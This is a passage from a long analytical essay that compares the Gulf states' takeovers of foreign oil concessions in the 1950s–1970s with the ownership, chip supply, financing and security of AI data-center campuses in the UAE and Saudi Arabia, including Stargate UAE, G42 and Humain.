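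The Gulf states used both taxes and ownership. They took 60 percent ownership in 1974, then raised taxes steeply that November. Based on Saudi figures from early 1974, the state's share of the value of a company barrel rose from about 65 percent to about 95 percent. In the inequality, such a large s leaves very little to gain from a takeover, yet Kuwait announced four months after the tax increase that it was taking the remaining 40 percent.

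Kuwait's purchase still made financial sense because the price was so low. If Kuwait's margins were similar to Saudi Arabia's, it earned 56 cents more on a barrel it owned than on one it only taxed. At an output of 2 million barrels a day, the last 40 percent would have repaid its $50.5 million price in under four months.

### How a boycott defeated Iran

Iran's takeover began with a quarrel over money. The Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, later BP, held the concession, and in 1949 it offered to pay Iran a modestly higher royalty. Hossein Makki, an opposition member of parliament, pointed out that Iran would get seven shillings a ton. Iraq was negotiating for eighteen, and Venezuela was receiving about thirty. Parliament rejected the offer, and the British refused to consider an even split of the profits.

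Iran's prime minister, Ali Razmara, was still arguing against nationalization when an extremist group assassinated him on March 7, 1951. Within thirteen days, both houses of parliament had passed Mohammad Mossadegh's nationalization bill, and Mossadegh soon became prime minister.

Britain sent warships to threaten the refinery city of Abadan, and its navy enforced an embargo on Iran's oil. The big oil companies, which Hickel describes as an effective buying cartel, refused to buy it. Anglo-Iranian could do without the Iranian fields for a time because it also owned half of the Kuwait Oil Company and nearly a quarter of the Iraq Petroleum Company. Iran had no comparable alternative, and its oil revenue fell almost to nothing.

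A coup backed by the CIA and Britain's MI6 removed Mossadegh in 1953. The next year Iran accepted a consortium of American, British and French companies alongside its national oil company. In the inequality, L had been close to the whole value of the oil, so the takeover would have left Iran worse off no matter how well it could run the fields.

The Saudi government was in a different position, because Aramco had agreed to split its profits evenly less than three months before Iran's vote. Mahdavi uses the two countries to test whether governments nationalize when they think they are getting an unfair share. Iran received an average of 41 cents per ton of oil produced between 1938 and 1951, while Saudi Arabia received $3.16. From 1943 to 1951, Iran's share of the revenue was 27 percent, with the rest going to the British side. The Saudi share was 62 percent.

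The Saudi percentage looks too high. The state's royalty in 1949 was only about a fifth of a barrel's value after costs, according to Bin Salman's figures. Mahdavi probably compares mainly what the Saudi and American governments collected, which leaves out much of Aramco's own profit. But the two companies clearly behaved differently. Anglo-Iranian had refused to offer its host country a fair share, while the president of Standard Oil of New Jersey, later Exxon, was already telling shareholders in 1951 that a fair share protected against nationalization.

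### What changed between 1951 and 1971

A boycott works only if nearly all the buyers join it. By the early 1970s, small independent companies were competing with the big ones for foreign oil. Hickel traces this partly to American import controls introduced in the late 1950s. The US government strictly limited established importers but gave import quotas to every refiner, including some that had no intention or means of importing oil. This increased the number of companies with the right to buy foreign oil.

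Oil supplies had also tightened. When Saudi Arabia cut off exports during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the companies found oil elsewhere. Demand then rose quickly, and by 1972 the American fields that had made up for earlier shortages were producing close to their limit. A company that lost a concession could no longer count on replacing the oil.

OPEC also tried to stop the expropriated companies from raising output in other member states, passing two resolutions in 1972 in support of Iraq's nationalization. Iran had lacked such support in 1951, when output from its neighbors' fields helped the companies manage without Iranian oil.

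Britain ended its military protection of the smaller Gulf states, including Qatar and Abu Dhabi, in late 1971. Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez (2022), in *Investing, Producing and Paying Taxes Under Weak Property Rights*, argue that a credible military threat made takeovers unfeasible before the new oil order of the 1970s. That is too strong as a general rule, since Mexico nationalized its oil in 1938 and Iraq took back most of its concession area in 1961. The argument is more persuasive for Qatar and Abu Dhabi than for Kuwait, which had been independent since 1961, or Saudi Arabia, which had never been a British protectorate.

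The same study shows how companies adapted when takeovers became easier. Among the big oil companies' projects that began production between 1974 and 1999, investment, production and tax payments came about two years later in countries with weak institutions than in countries with strong ones. Paltseva and colleagues compared these projects with others from the 1960s and concluded that the greater risk of expropriation had caused the delay. A company that holds back some of its investment gives the government a reason to delay a takeover, because part of the project's value still depends on the company staying.

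| | Iran, 1951 | Gulf states, early 1970s |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers | Big companies refused the oil | Independents also competed for it |
| Replacement oil | Available from neighboring states | Scarce, and OPEC opposed its use |
| British forces | Warships off Abadan | Withdrawn by the end of 1971 |
| Company's offer | Refused an even split | Agreed to sell a quarter share |

The companies still had some power, as Iraq's fall in output in 1972 showed, but a government that took over their operations would probably lose much less than it would have twenty years earlier.

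### How governments learned from one another

No government could be sure that a boycott would fail until somebody tested it. Kobrin (1985), in *Diffusion as an Explanation of Oil Nationalization*, treats each nationalization as information for other governments. Mexico's experience in 1938 and Iran's in 1951 discouraged imitators because the companies cut both countries off from foreign markets. In 1971 Algeria took over French oilfields and Libya took over BP's operations, and industry sanctions failed to reverse either takeover. Other governments could then see that conditions had changed. Kobrin's statistical test was consistent with this account.

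Mahdavi also estimates that a nationalization in one country raised the chance of another elsewhere. The effect was strongest one year later and slight after more than two years. Takeovers in the same region had a larger effect than those farther away. Events in the Gulf closely followed this pattern in the year after Libya took its 51 percent.

Imitation is hard to distinguish from a common cause. Governments facing the same rising prices and weakened companies might have acted at about the same time even if none had copied another. Imitation is a more convincing explanation in the Gulf than the statistics alone could make it, because Yamani warned the companies about the radical governments.

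The wave also extended far beyond oil. Kobrin counted forced divestments, in which a government makes foreign owners give up their shares, in developing countries from 1960 to 1979. Later research extended the count, and Kennedy (1992), in *Relations between transnational corporations and Governments of host countries*, reports 598 acts of expropriation in 79 countries between 1960 and 1985. An "act" covers all the companies that a country takes over in one industry in one year, so a single giant oil company can count the same as 233 tea estates in Sri Lanka.

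Most of these expropriations took place in the 1970s. Bucheli and Decker, in *Expropriations of foreign property and political alliances*, put natural resources at about 40 percent of the expropriations of the 1960s and 1970s and manufacturing at 27 percent. In about 90 percent of cases, governments selected particular companies or industries.

Kennedy found that 28 of more than 300 governments were responsible for 374 of the 598 acts. Many of their leaders had come to power through coups, revolutions or struggles against colonial rule and wanted to end their countries' dependence on foreigners. The 28 include the governments of Iraq, Libya and Algeria but none of the four Gulf monarchies. This supports the view that revolutionary governments took the early risks and the monarchies benefited from their example.

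Kobrin and Kennedy disagree about how much politics drove the takeovers. In *Foreign enterprise and forced divestment in LDCs* (1980), Kobrin describes forced divestment as one of several policies a host government can use to make a foreign subsidiary follow national priorities instead of its parent's global strategy. In this view, a government takes over a company when other controls don't work well enough. Kennedy thinks governments were reacting mainly against foreign dependence and the legacy of colonialism.

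Their disagreement matters for Vernon's argument about learning. Kobrin thought expropriations declined after the 1970s largely because developing countries had got better at regulating foreign companies. A government that knows the business well can take it over more easily, but it can also tax and supervise it more effectively, which leaves less reason to own it. Learning can therefore raise s as well as q in the inequality. The Gulf states, for example, raised taxes in November 1974, although this did not stop the takeovers.

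One of Kobrin's less flattering reasons for the decline was that governments had already nationalized almost all their mining and oil by 1976. Minor (1994) found that expropriations kept falling through 1992 and thought they were unlikely to return soon, but the Venezuelan and Russian cases followed within fifteen years.

### What leaders wanted

In a later account for ISEP, an energy policy institute at Johns Hopkins University, Mahdavi writes that leaders nationalize when they see others getting better deals. Makki's comparison of Iranian, Iraqi and Venezuelan royalties in 1949 is an early example, and Iran's reaction to Yamani's 1972 agreement is another.

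Mahdavi's *Power Grab* (2020) argues that rulers, especially dictators, nationalize to stay in power. Mahdavi told UC Santa Barbara that the decision is a gamble, because it brings in money that helps a leader now but risks trouble later. According to a discussion of the book in the Texas National Security Review, the risk is greater when the state takes over operations as well as ownership. The state can then set the pace of production, but it may pump too much and neglect exploration and new technology.

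The Gulf monarchies mostly avoided that gamble by keeping the foreign staff and buyers. There is also little sign that they needed the money to survive. Higher prices had already raised Saudi Arabia's income enormously, and its government let the purchase of the last 40 percent of Aramco drag on for years. The explanation fits Kuwait better, because its ministers had to answer to an elected assembly.

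Kuwait is a difficult case for the finding that democracy protects foreign investors, because it had the most active parliament of the four states and moved to full ownership first. Christensen (2010) offers a possible explanation in *Democracy and Expropriations*. Constraints on a government and competition for office can have opposite effects on the risk of expropriation, and where political competition is low or moderate, more of it can increase that risk. Data from 27 developing countries supported this argument. It fits Kuwait, where the Assembly could punish a minister for a weak deal.

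Lee's *Petro-friends* (2021) argues, contrary to Mahdavi's emphasis, that foreign ownership of the oil industry improves a leader's chances of staying in office. This is consistent with the security explanation for Abu Dhabi's decision to stop at 60 percent. Lee and Mahdavi could both be right if a ruler's choice depends on whether he fears his own people, and so wants money, or fears his neighbors, and so wants powerful friends.

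### Why manufacturing was different

If foreign companies always lost bargaining power after they invested, manufacturers should have lost ground to host governments as oil companies did. *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (Kobrin, 1987) checked this using data on 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries. It judged the result of each bargain mainly by how much of the subsidiary the American parent owned.

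Bargaining power helped explain these results, but companies in manufacturing did not steadily lose power as they had in oil and mining. Hosts could gain power where the technology was mature and the subsidiary was not closely tied to the parent's international network. Where technology kept changing and production was spread across countries, companies lost power very slowly and sometimes gained it. Even if a host learned to run its existing factory, the parent would by then have developed a better product or process.

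An international network also protects the parent company. A factory that makes parts for its sister plants, or depends on them for its own, may be worth very little to a government that takes over that factory alone. Any refinery can use the oil from a well, as long as somebody will buy it. Fast-changing technology and dependence on a network both keep q low in the inequality, whatever happens to V.

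Brazil and Mexico supplied a third of the observations, which could have distorted the results. Kobrin checked by allowing for each country separately, and nearly all the other estimates stayed the same. A more serious limitation is that the study compares different subsidiaries instead of following the same ones for decades. It therefore shows that companies with newer technology had stronger positions, but the longer-term trend has to be partly inferred. It also covers ordinary factories of the early 1980s, though it is the closest of these studies to a business whose most valuable equipment soon goes out of date.

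Oil is not always a mature industry. Vernon recognized that companies could recover their original advantages when the technology became more demanding or an efficient operation had to be larger. Kobrin gives the example of oil in deep or difficult offshore areas, and in fields where the easily produced oil is gone. Abu Dhabi's sale of a stake in Upper Zakum to ExxonMobil in 2006 is a later example.

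### Which explanation fits the Gulf best?

The companies accepted a 20 percent state share in principle in March 1972, when the posted price of Saudi Arabia's main oil was still under $3 a barrel. The loss of their defenses can explain why they gave in, while the great price rise came too late to be the cause. King Faisal's threat was believable because there were other buyers for the oil and because Algeria and Libya had already taken over foreign companies without suffering Iran's fate.

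High oil prices help explain why the governments' stakes rose so quickly from 25 to 60 percent, because they made owning a barrel much more profitable than taxing it. Libya's 51 percent stake also encouraged the increase. Once the tax increases of November 1974 had taken most of the companies' profits, the remaining purchases had more to do with sovereignty, rivalry among the Gulf states and the very low price of the shares.

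Vernon's theory best explains why the companies were vulnerable to takeovers, but it explains their timing poorly. Aramco's fields were just as immovable in 1960 as in 1974. The Saudi state also didn't wait until it could manage without foreigners. The host governments kept q high mostly by keeping the companies' staff and sales networks, and only partly by learning to replace them.

Weak institutions explain even less about the timing. All four states were monarchies with few checks on the ruler both before and after the takeovers. This may help explain why they could break the 1972 agreement, but not why they broke it within two years.

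These judgments rest on very few independent cases. The four states negotiated together in 1972 and watched one another afterwards, so their takeovers are closer to one event than to four. Higher prices, new buyers, Britain's withdrawal and the North African takeovers also came within about three years of one another, so it is nearly impossible to measure how much each contributed to the Gulf takeovers.

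There is even less evidence on learning. Mahdavi finds that the number of years since a country first produced oil had no clear effect on the chance of nationalization. But this is at best a rough measure of experience, because a country could produce oil for decades without its own people managing any of it, as Aramco's senior posts showed. The result therefore doesn't prove that learning was unimportant.

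## Who owns and controls the Gulf's AI campuses?

None of the four oil states owned any part of its main concession in 1970. By contrast, Gulf companies own much of the AI campuses from the start. In Abu Dhabi, the Emirati company G42 is constructing and paying for the first buildings of the largest campus, and it probably owns the first chips too. American companies will run the machines and use most of the capacity. In Saudi Arabia, the state-backed company Humain is building data centers and buying chips in its own name.

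The contracts behind these projects are secret. The rent that Socal agreed to pay in 1933 is now public, but the rent and length of the lease at the Abu Dhabi campus are not. Outsiders rely on announcements, anonymous officials and estimates, which do not always agree.

### The Abu Dhabi campus and its partners

Donald Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled the UAE–US AI Campus on May 15, 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 10-square-mile site with 5 gigawatts of capacity, the largest AI campus outside the United States. The industry measures data centers by the power they draw. One gigawatt is roughly what a city the size of San Francisco uses.

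A week later, six companies announced Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster planned as the first fifth of the campus. *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (mohamedbinzayed.ae, 2025), on the UAE president's website, lists them as G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and Cisco. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, puts the cost at $30 billion. The research group Epoch AI estimates $37.9 billion in *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in its data center directory.

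G42 is hard to classify as public or private, and "state-linked" is probably the most accurate short description. It is controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, who is the president's brother, the national security adviser and the chairman of Abu Dhabi's council on AI. Microsoft also owns part of G42, having invested $1.5 billion, and has a seat on the board, according to *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

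The partners in Stargate UAE have announced roles that look more like those of a landlord, tenants and suppliers than those of co-owners, although Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) calls the project a joint venture. Nvidia sells the chips. Cisco signed a memorandum of understanding to be the "preferred technology partner" for networking and security, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, is OpenAI's partner in the original American Stargate project, but its contribution in Abu Dhabi is undisclosed.

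The role of MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, is also unclear. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* (2025) names it as one of OpenAI's partners in Stargate UAE, alongside SoftBank and Oracle, but MGX is not on the official list.

### Land, buildings and power

G42 is funding the construction of Stargate UAE, according to Wall Street Journal reporting reproduced in *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog, 2025). Its subsidiary Khazna is developing the site. Khazna used to belong to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, and Arab News' *Oil to algorithms* reports that G42 now owns most of it. Khazna controls more than 70 percent of the UAE's data center market.

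Khazna has also borrowed from two Abu Dhabi banks. EnterpriseAM reported that ADCB and FAB lent it $2.6 billion for ten years to build new sites in Abu Dhabi, Dubai and Ajman. The loan is small compared with the cost of Stargate UAE, and G42 has not disclosed how it is financing the rest.

The legal owner of the land and the terms on which G42 holds it are undisclosed too. Accounts of its size differ. The US government gives 10 square miles, or about 26 square kilometers, while The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025) gives 19.2 square kilometers.

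The campus is to run on nuclear, solar and gas power. South Korea, already a partner in the UAE's nuclear plant, has agreed to help build a power grid for Stargate. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, estimates that the full campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand. No operator could easily replace a supply of that size, so the provider will have strong leverage over the site. The price of the power and any guarantee of supply are undisclosed.

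### Who buys the chips?

Under the outline agreement of May 2025, the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. Patel and colleagues report that G42 was to keep 20 percent (up to 100,000 chips a year) and American companies were to get the rest (up to 400,000).

The deliveries that followed were much smaller. In July 2025 the US Commerce Department did not plan to approve any chips for G42 itself, according to the Wall Street Journal. In November it authorized G42 and Humain to each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, the Middle East Institute reported. The first advanced chips had reached the UAE by early May 2026, according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026).

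The Emirati company G42, not OpenAI or Oracle, is buying these 35,000 chips. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 secures Nvidia chips but says needs far more* (2025) reports that Nvidia would sell them to G42 for the first phase of the campus. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* also describes Emirati companies and funds as the purchasers. Epoch AI lists the chips at Stargate UAE as "likely" owned by G42 and used by OpenAI.

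G42 may not own all the later ones. Gulf Today's *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025) expected about 100,000 Nvidia chips in the part due to open in 2026. If that means the first 200 megawatts, each chip accounts for about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling. The whole 1-gigawatt cluster would then need:

1,000,000 kilowatts ÷ 2 kilowatts per chip = 500,000 chips

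G42's yearly quota would cover only enough chips for 200 megawatts, so equipping Stargate UAE alone would take five years of imports. Yet in October 2025 G42 expected to finish the cluster in three years, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). Unless Washington raises G42's share, American companies will probably have to buy many of the chips. They would then own machines in a building that G42 owns. Epoch AI allows for this possibility, naming "G42 and/or Oracle" as possible buyers.

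By the same arithmetic, 35,000 chips would use about 70 megawatts. Semafor reported that G42 had secured all the chips it needed for the first phase, which is hard to reconcile with a 200-megawatt first phase unless the authorization counted multi-processor modules as single chips. The embassy says more shipments are on the way.

Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) reports that G42's latest American authorization will lapse at the start of April 2027 unless G42 has "become an American company" by then. It is unclear what would satisfy this condition. An American majority shareholder would change who owns the campus far more than a new headquarters in the United States would. The United States is now pressing a company from the host state to become American, whereas in the 1970s the host states pressed American companies to hand over their shares.

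### Who operates Stargate UAE, and who will use it?

G42 says it is building the cluster for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. The companies have not disclosed how OpenAI and Oracle will divide the work or what happens if one of them wants to leave. Under a similar plan, G42 is to build the rest of the campus and several American companies are to help operate it.

The US government's announcement reserves the campus's computing capacity for American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers. The partners have also promised computing to local users. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said that Stargate UAE would have enough capacity to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. G42 plans to use its own chips for customers in energy and health care as well as for hyperscalers. These promises are compatible with the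 announcement if local users buy their computing through an American cloud company, or if G42 counts as an approved provider.

G42 is also becoming a local seller of OpenAI's products. On November 2, 2026, its subsidiary Inception42 signed a five-year deal with OpenAI to supply its models to Emirati companies, schools and public bodies, according to *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026). Aramco had no comparable business when the Saudi state bought its first shares, because its American owners handled all its sales.

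The other 4 gigawatts had no confirmed tenants in September 2025. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI were in talks with G42, and Google and Microsoft were furthest along. A month later, Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) described the talks with Google and Microsoft as advanced. G42 also wanted to buy chips from other American makers, including Cerebras, in which it owns a stake.

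### Are the first 200 megawatts running?

As of early December 2026, there was no public confirmation that they were. The forecasts had narrowed to the third quarter of 2026 and then become vaguer again:

| Date of statement | Expected start of the first 200 megawatts |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | During 2026 |
| December 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
| June 2026 | Before the end of 2026 |
| October 2026 | During 2026, with no date |

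Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the head of Mubadala, made the December 2025 forecast when more than 5,000 workers were on the site. The later statements appear in TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) and EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). The Emirati embassy mentions 500 megawatts in 2026, but nobody building the site seems to have promised that.

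Epoch AI's entry, updated on November 18, shows no capacity in operation and projects that the first two buildings will open around December 1. But its latest satellite image was a year old, so the projection is based mainly on the pace of construction in November 2025. A similar data center in Ajman, another emirate, was more than a year late. Epoch AI's median estimate for the full gigawatt is January 2028.

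OpenAI already runs some of its models inside the UAE. Abu Dhabi's government is testing an AI system that checks food import applications, and Stanciuc reports that the system uses processors in Emirati data centers. This does not show that Stargate UAE has opened, because G42's cloud business was running AI chips at Khazna's other sites before construction of Stargate UAE began.

### Saudi Arabia's Humain

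Humain is part of a more openly state-led plan. The Public Investment Fund, Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, finances Humain's data centers directly. A second state fund has committed $1.2 billion to AI infrastructure, and the energy ministry is building power plants to supply the sites. Humain aims for 1.9 gigawatts of capacity by 2030 and about 6 gigawatts by 2034.

In *The Landlord Question*, an analysis for the Arab Gulf States Institute, Marks argues that Saudi Arabia is becoming an AI landlord, which owns the building, supplies the power and writes the lease, while the tenant brings the chips, models and customers. Low power prices are a large part of the attraction. Cloud companies in Saudi Arabia pay 4.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, while American industry pays an average of about 9 cents. Marks warns that these low prices could become expensive for the state if AI data centers grow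 to use 11.6 percent of the country's electricity by 2030, as a Saudi research center projects in its high-growth case.

The landlord description leaves out Humain's large chip purchases. In 2025 Humain planned to install about 500 megawatts of AMD equipment, worth roughly $10 billion, and another 500 megawatts from Nvidia, beginning with 18,000 GB300s. That November it also signed an agreement allowing it to buy up to 600,000 Nvidia processors over three years for sites in Saudi Arabia and the United States. The American authorization that month covered 35,000, about 6 percent of that number.

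American companies take part in several ways:

- Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, has a $5 billion agreement with Humain for an "AI Zone" that will run on AWS's platforms. The two are developing a site near Riyadh, whose ownership is undisclosed.
- xAI plans to train its own models in the kingdom.
- OpenAI offers its most advanced open models from Saudi data centers.
- Oracle has promised to invest $14 billion in Saudi Arabia over ten years.

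Humain's chief executive told Semafor in 2025 that its existing data centers and those under construction had sold out. Marks doubts that demand will keep up with the plans, because American AI developers have committed most of their training work through 2027 to other suppliers. Both could be right, since the sold-out sites were only a small part of the planned 6 gigawatts.

It is also uncertain who would control a model that an American company trained there. Marks points out that Saudi Arabia's data law covers personal data and was not written with AI models in mind. It is unclear whether the Saudi government could refuse if the US government demanded information about such a model.

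In September 2026, Humain planned to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors for data centers in the kingdom, according to Al Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). If the new investors receive shares in the sites, foreign ownership will grow from a low starting point, whereas at Aramco it fell from 100 percent to zero.

### Microsoft, Amazon and the smaller states

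Microsoft is the biggest buyer of G42's capacity and also a shareholder with a vote on how the company is run. The size of its stake and any special rights attached to it are undisclosed. No American company had this kind of position in a Gulf state oil company in the 1970s.

Amazon comes closest to the old pattern of a foreign company running its own assets. It operates cloud data centers in the UAE and Bahrain under its own name, apparently without a state-linked partner in charge. These are ordinary cloud sites, much smaller than the planned AI campuses, and they serve a wide range of customers.

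Qatar has so far been more important as an investor than as a host. It has signed an American-led declaration on AI supply chains, and its sovereign wealth fund has bought stakes in two American AI developers. Kuwait, the first of the four states to own all of its main oil company, has played little part in building large AI campuses.

| Project | Buildings | Chips | Operator | Main users | Undisclosed |
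|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE (1 GW) | G42, through Khazna | Probably G42 at first | OpenAI and Oracle | OpenAI and local customers | Rent, length of lease, exit terms, any ownership shares |
| Rest of the Abu Dhabi campus (4 GW) | G42 is to build them | Mostly American companies, if the 80/20 split applies | American companies with G42 | American cloud companies, if they sign | Tenants and all terms |
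| Humain's own sites (about 6 GW by 2034) | Humain | Humain | Humain | Cloud customers and AI developers | Most customer contracts |
| Humain and AWS, near Riyadh | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Services run on AWS's platforms | Cloud customers | Division of ownership |
| Amazon's sites in the UAE and Bahrain | Apparently Amazon | Apparently Amazon | Amazon | Cloud customers | Land and power terms |

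In the first three rows, a state-linked company is the landlord or lead owner from the beginning, whereas Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar and Abu Dhabi had to wait decades for their first shares in the main oil concessions. Abu Dhabi stopped at 60 percent of the oilfields in 1974. At Stargate UAE, the host's side already has a larger share of the buildings than that, so it has much less left to buy, which changes what a takeover could mean.

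The owner of the buildings does not necessarily control the work inside them. G42 may own the chips and still depend on OpenAI for the models and on Oracle to keep the cluster running. This resembles Aramco in the early 1980s, when the Saudi state owned the whole company and an American-led organization still ran it. But Aramco's staff worked for the company the state had bought, while OpenAI and Oracle are separate companies with their own software and customers.

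The host has also taken on a different kind of risk. Socal paid for the Saudi wells and pipelines, and the king received rent while the company looked for oil. G42 is paying for buildings before most of the tenants have signed, so the host owns the expensive assets that can't be moved.

### Gulf money in American AI companies

The Gulf states have also bought into the American companies that will use the campuses. The known investments include:

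| Gulf investor | American company or project | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| MGX (Abu Dhabi) | Stargate in the United States | Early investor with OpenAI and SoftBank; share undisclosed |
| MGX | OpenAI | A main backer of a $6.6 billion funding round in 2024 |
| Mubadala (Abu Dhabi) | Anthropic | Took over a stake from the failed crypto exchange FTX in 2024 |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic | "Significant investor" in a $13 billion round in 2025 |
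| MGX and Qatar Investment Authority | xAI | Joined a $20 billion round, announced in January 2026 |
| Humain | xAI | $3 billion, before xAI's merger with SpaceX |
| MGX | Aligned Data Centers | Member of a group that agreed to pay $40 billion for the company |

Most of these details come from Phenomenal World. The funding figures are totals for each round, and the Gulf investors' own contributions are mostly undisclosed. In November 2026, Gulf funds were reportedly discussing a further OpenAI round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*).

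The UAE agreed to some of this investment in exchange for the Abu Dhabi campus. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes the agreement as two investments, one in the Abu Dhabi cluster and one by the UAE in American Stargate sites. David Sacks, then Trump's chief AI adviser, said that the UAE would fund data centers in the United States "at least as large and powerful" as those at home. If that applies to the whole campus, the UAE would fund at least 5 gigawatts of American data centers. Five gigawatts would cost about $190 billion at Epoch AI's estimated cost per gigawatt for Stargate UAE, but no schedule for such spending is public.

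G42 already has a small presence in the United States. In 2025 its cloud business was running a 10-megawatt data center in Texas and a 70-megawatt campus in New York State.

Yamani had wanted a similar stake in the oil companies' refining and sales business, but Kuwait and Saudi Arabia didn't buy into refining and sales abroad until the 1980s, after they had taken over production. The Gulf's AI investors have bought into the AI business abroad before their own campuses are finished.

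The Gulf funds hold minority stakes in the American companies, and there is little sign that these bring control. MGX's investment in OpenAI does not give Abu Dhabi the right to choose which models run at Stargate UAE. The stakes do give the funds a reason to want the companies to prosper, and they place a good deal of Gulf money under American law.

### The Iran war and the new plan for the campus

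The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on February 28, 2026. Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces, and in March it damaged two of Amazon's data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to Reuters.

In April Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. Being near the base may have seemed to protect the site in 2025, but the base was a target in the war.

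The UAE then began revising the whole plan. Six people described the review to Reuters, and four of them said the single 5-gigawatt campus would now probably become a network of data centers around the country. The options include building some centers underground and putting the most sensitive systems, such as those holding military data, inside mountains. Planners are also adding missile and drone interceptors and electronic jammers to the design, and may use blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling.

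The first phase is to stay where it is, with some added protection. G42 says work is going ahead as planned and that it continuously reviews the details. Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a final decision, or how the changes would affect the cost and schedule. Al Eqtisadiah reported that work on the campus had continued through the war after the companies took measures to protect their staff.

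If the campus were dispersed, G42 might need land from governments other than Abu Dhabi's. The mountains that might shelter the data centers are mostly in Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, which have their own rulers.

The new design also makes the host state more important to the daily running of the sites. OpenAI and Oracle can manage the computers, but they rely on the state for air defense. Oil companies in the 1970s also relied on others for protection, but an oilfield could lose some wells and keep producing from the rest. A data center is more fragile because damage to its power or cooling can stop every machine in the building.

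## What could Washington do then, and what can it do now?

In the 1970s the US government did not try to stop Saudi Arabia and its neighbors from taking over the oil companies. It needed Saudi oil and goodwill, objected mainly to takeovers without payment, and left the bargaining to the companies. Washington is much more involved in the AI campuses, because American export rules determine who in the Gulf may receive advanced AI chips. But since July 2026 the main chip buyers in the UAE have not needed a license, while those in Saudi Arabia still do.

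### Why the United States did not stop the oil takeovers

American policy accepted that a government could expropriate a foreign company if it paid. A policy statement of early 1972 warned that countries that took American firms without "prompt, adequate and effective compensation" should expect no new economic benefits from the United States. GAO pointed out that this threat was a weak deterrent to the main oil exporters, which received little or no American aid.

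The United States also had strong reasons to stay on good terms with the Saudis. In mid-1973 it was importing 35 percent of its oil, and government experts expected the share to reach about half by 1980, with 7 million barrels a day or more coming from the Middle East. Saudi Arabia had one and three-quarter times as much oil as the Western Hemisphere. A dispute over who owned Aramco would have put that supply at risk.

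The State Department's oil office had a staff of four. Its officials did not attend the negotiations and relied on the two sides to tell them what was happening. This suited the companies, which had long been wary of government partners. In 1943 Aramco's American owners had discussed giving the US government shares in the company in return for protection. President Roosevelt approved the purchase, but the owners backed out, partly because they feared government control. Opposition from the oil industry and the Senate then defeated both a government-backed pipeline and an oil agreement with Britain. By 1972, Washington had no stake in Aramco and no oil treaty to invoke.

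Irwin proposed no action in his October 1972 memorandum to Nixon. He thought consumers would accept the deal given the companies' "limited negotiating leverage". The State Department would follow events and stay in touch with the companies. Four months earlier, Katz had wanted Washington to support a boycott of Iraq's nationalized oil, so officials treated a negotiated sale differently from a seizure.

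In March 1976, talks were held in Panama City on the Saudi takeover of the rest of Aramco. According to a White House note, the US government had not been in contact with the Saudis about them. It expected the companies to go on exploring, helping to sell the oil and providing technical expertise, which may explain the lack of alarm. The note also quotes Frank Zarb, the head of the Federal Energy Administration, who used the news to urge Congress to make the country independent of foreign oil and did not ask for any protection for the companies.

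Closer involvement by Washington might not have changed much. GAO found no reliable evidence that the negotiations would have ended differently if the State Department had known the details. But it concluded that the agreements of 1971 and 1972, together with American policy toward Israel, had made the American oil supply less secure.

### How the companies bargained together

Washington helped the companies by letting them negotiate as a group. American antitrust law normally bars competitors from agreeing on prices. In January 1971, as talks with OPEC's Gulf members were starting in Tehran, the Justice Department told the companies in letters that it did not intend to sue them over a joint approach.

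The companies then offered all the OPEC countries a single five-year settlement, so that no government could use a neighbor's better terms to ask for more. They also signed a Sharing Agreement, under which they would supply oil to any company whose production Libya cut.

The plan for a single settlement failed almost at once. Libya and Algeria denounced it, and the Shah of Iran and Yamani had already threatened to stop production. Nixon sent Irwin, then under secretary of state, to Iran, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait. The three countries' leaders complained that the companies had treated them unfairly for years, but promised that a Gulf agreement would hold regardless of what Libya obtained. A Gulf agreement, however, meant separate talks, which the companies had wanted to avoid.

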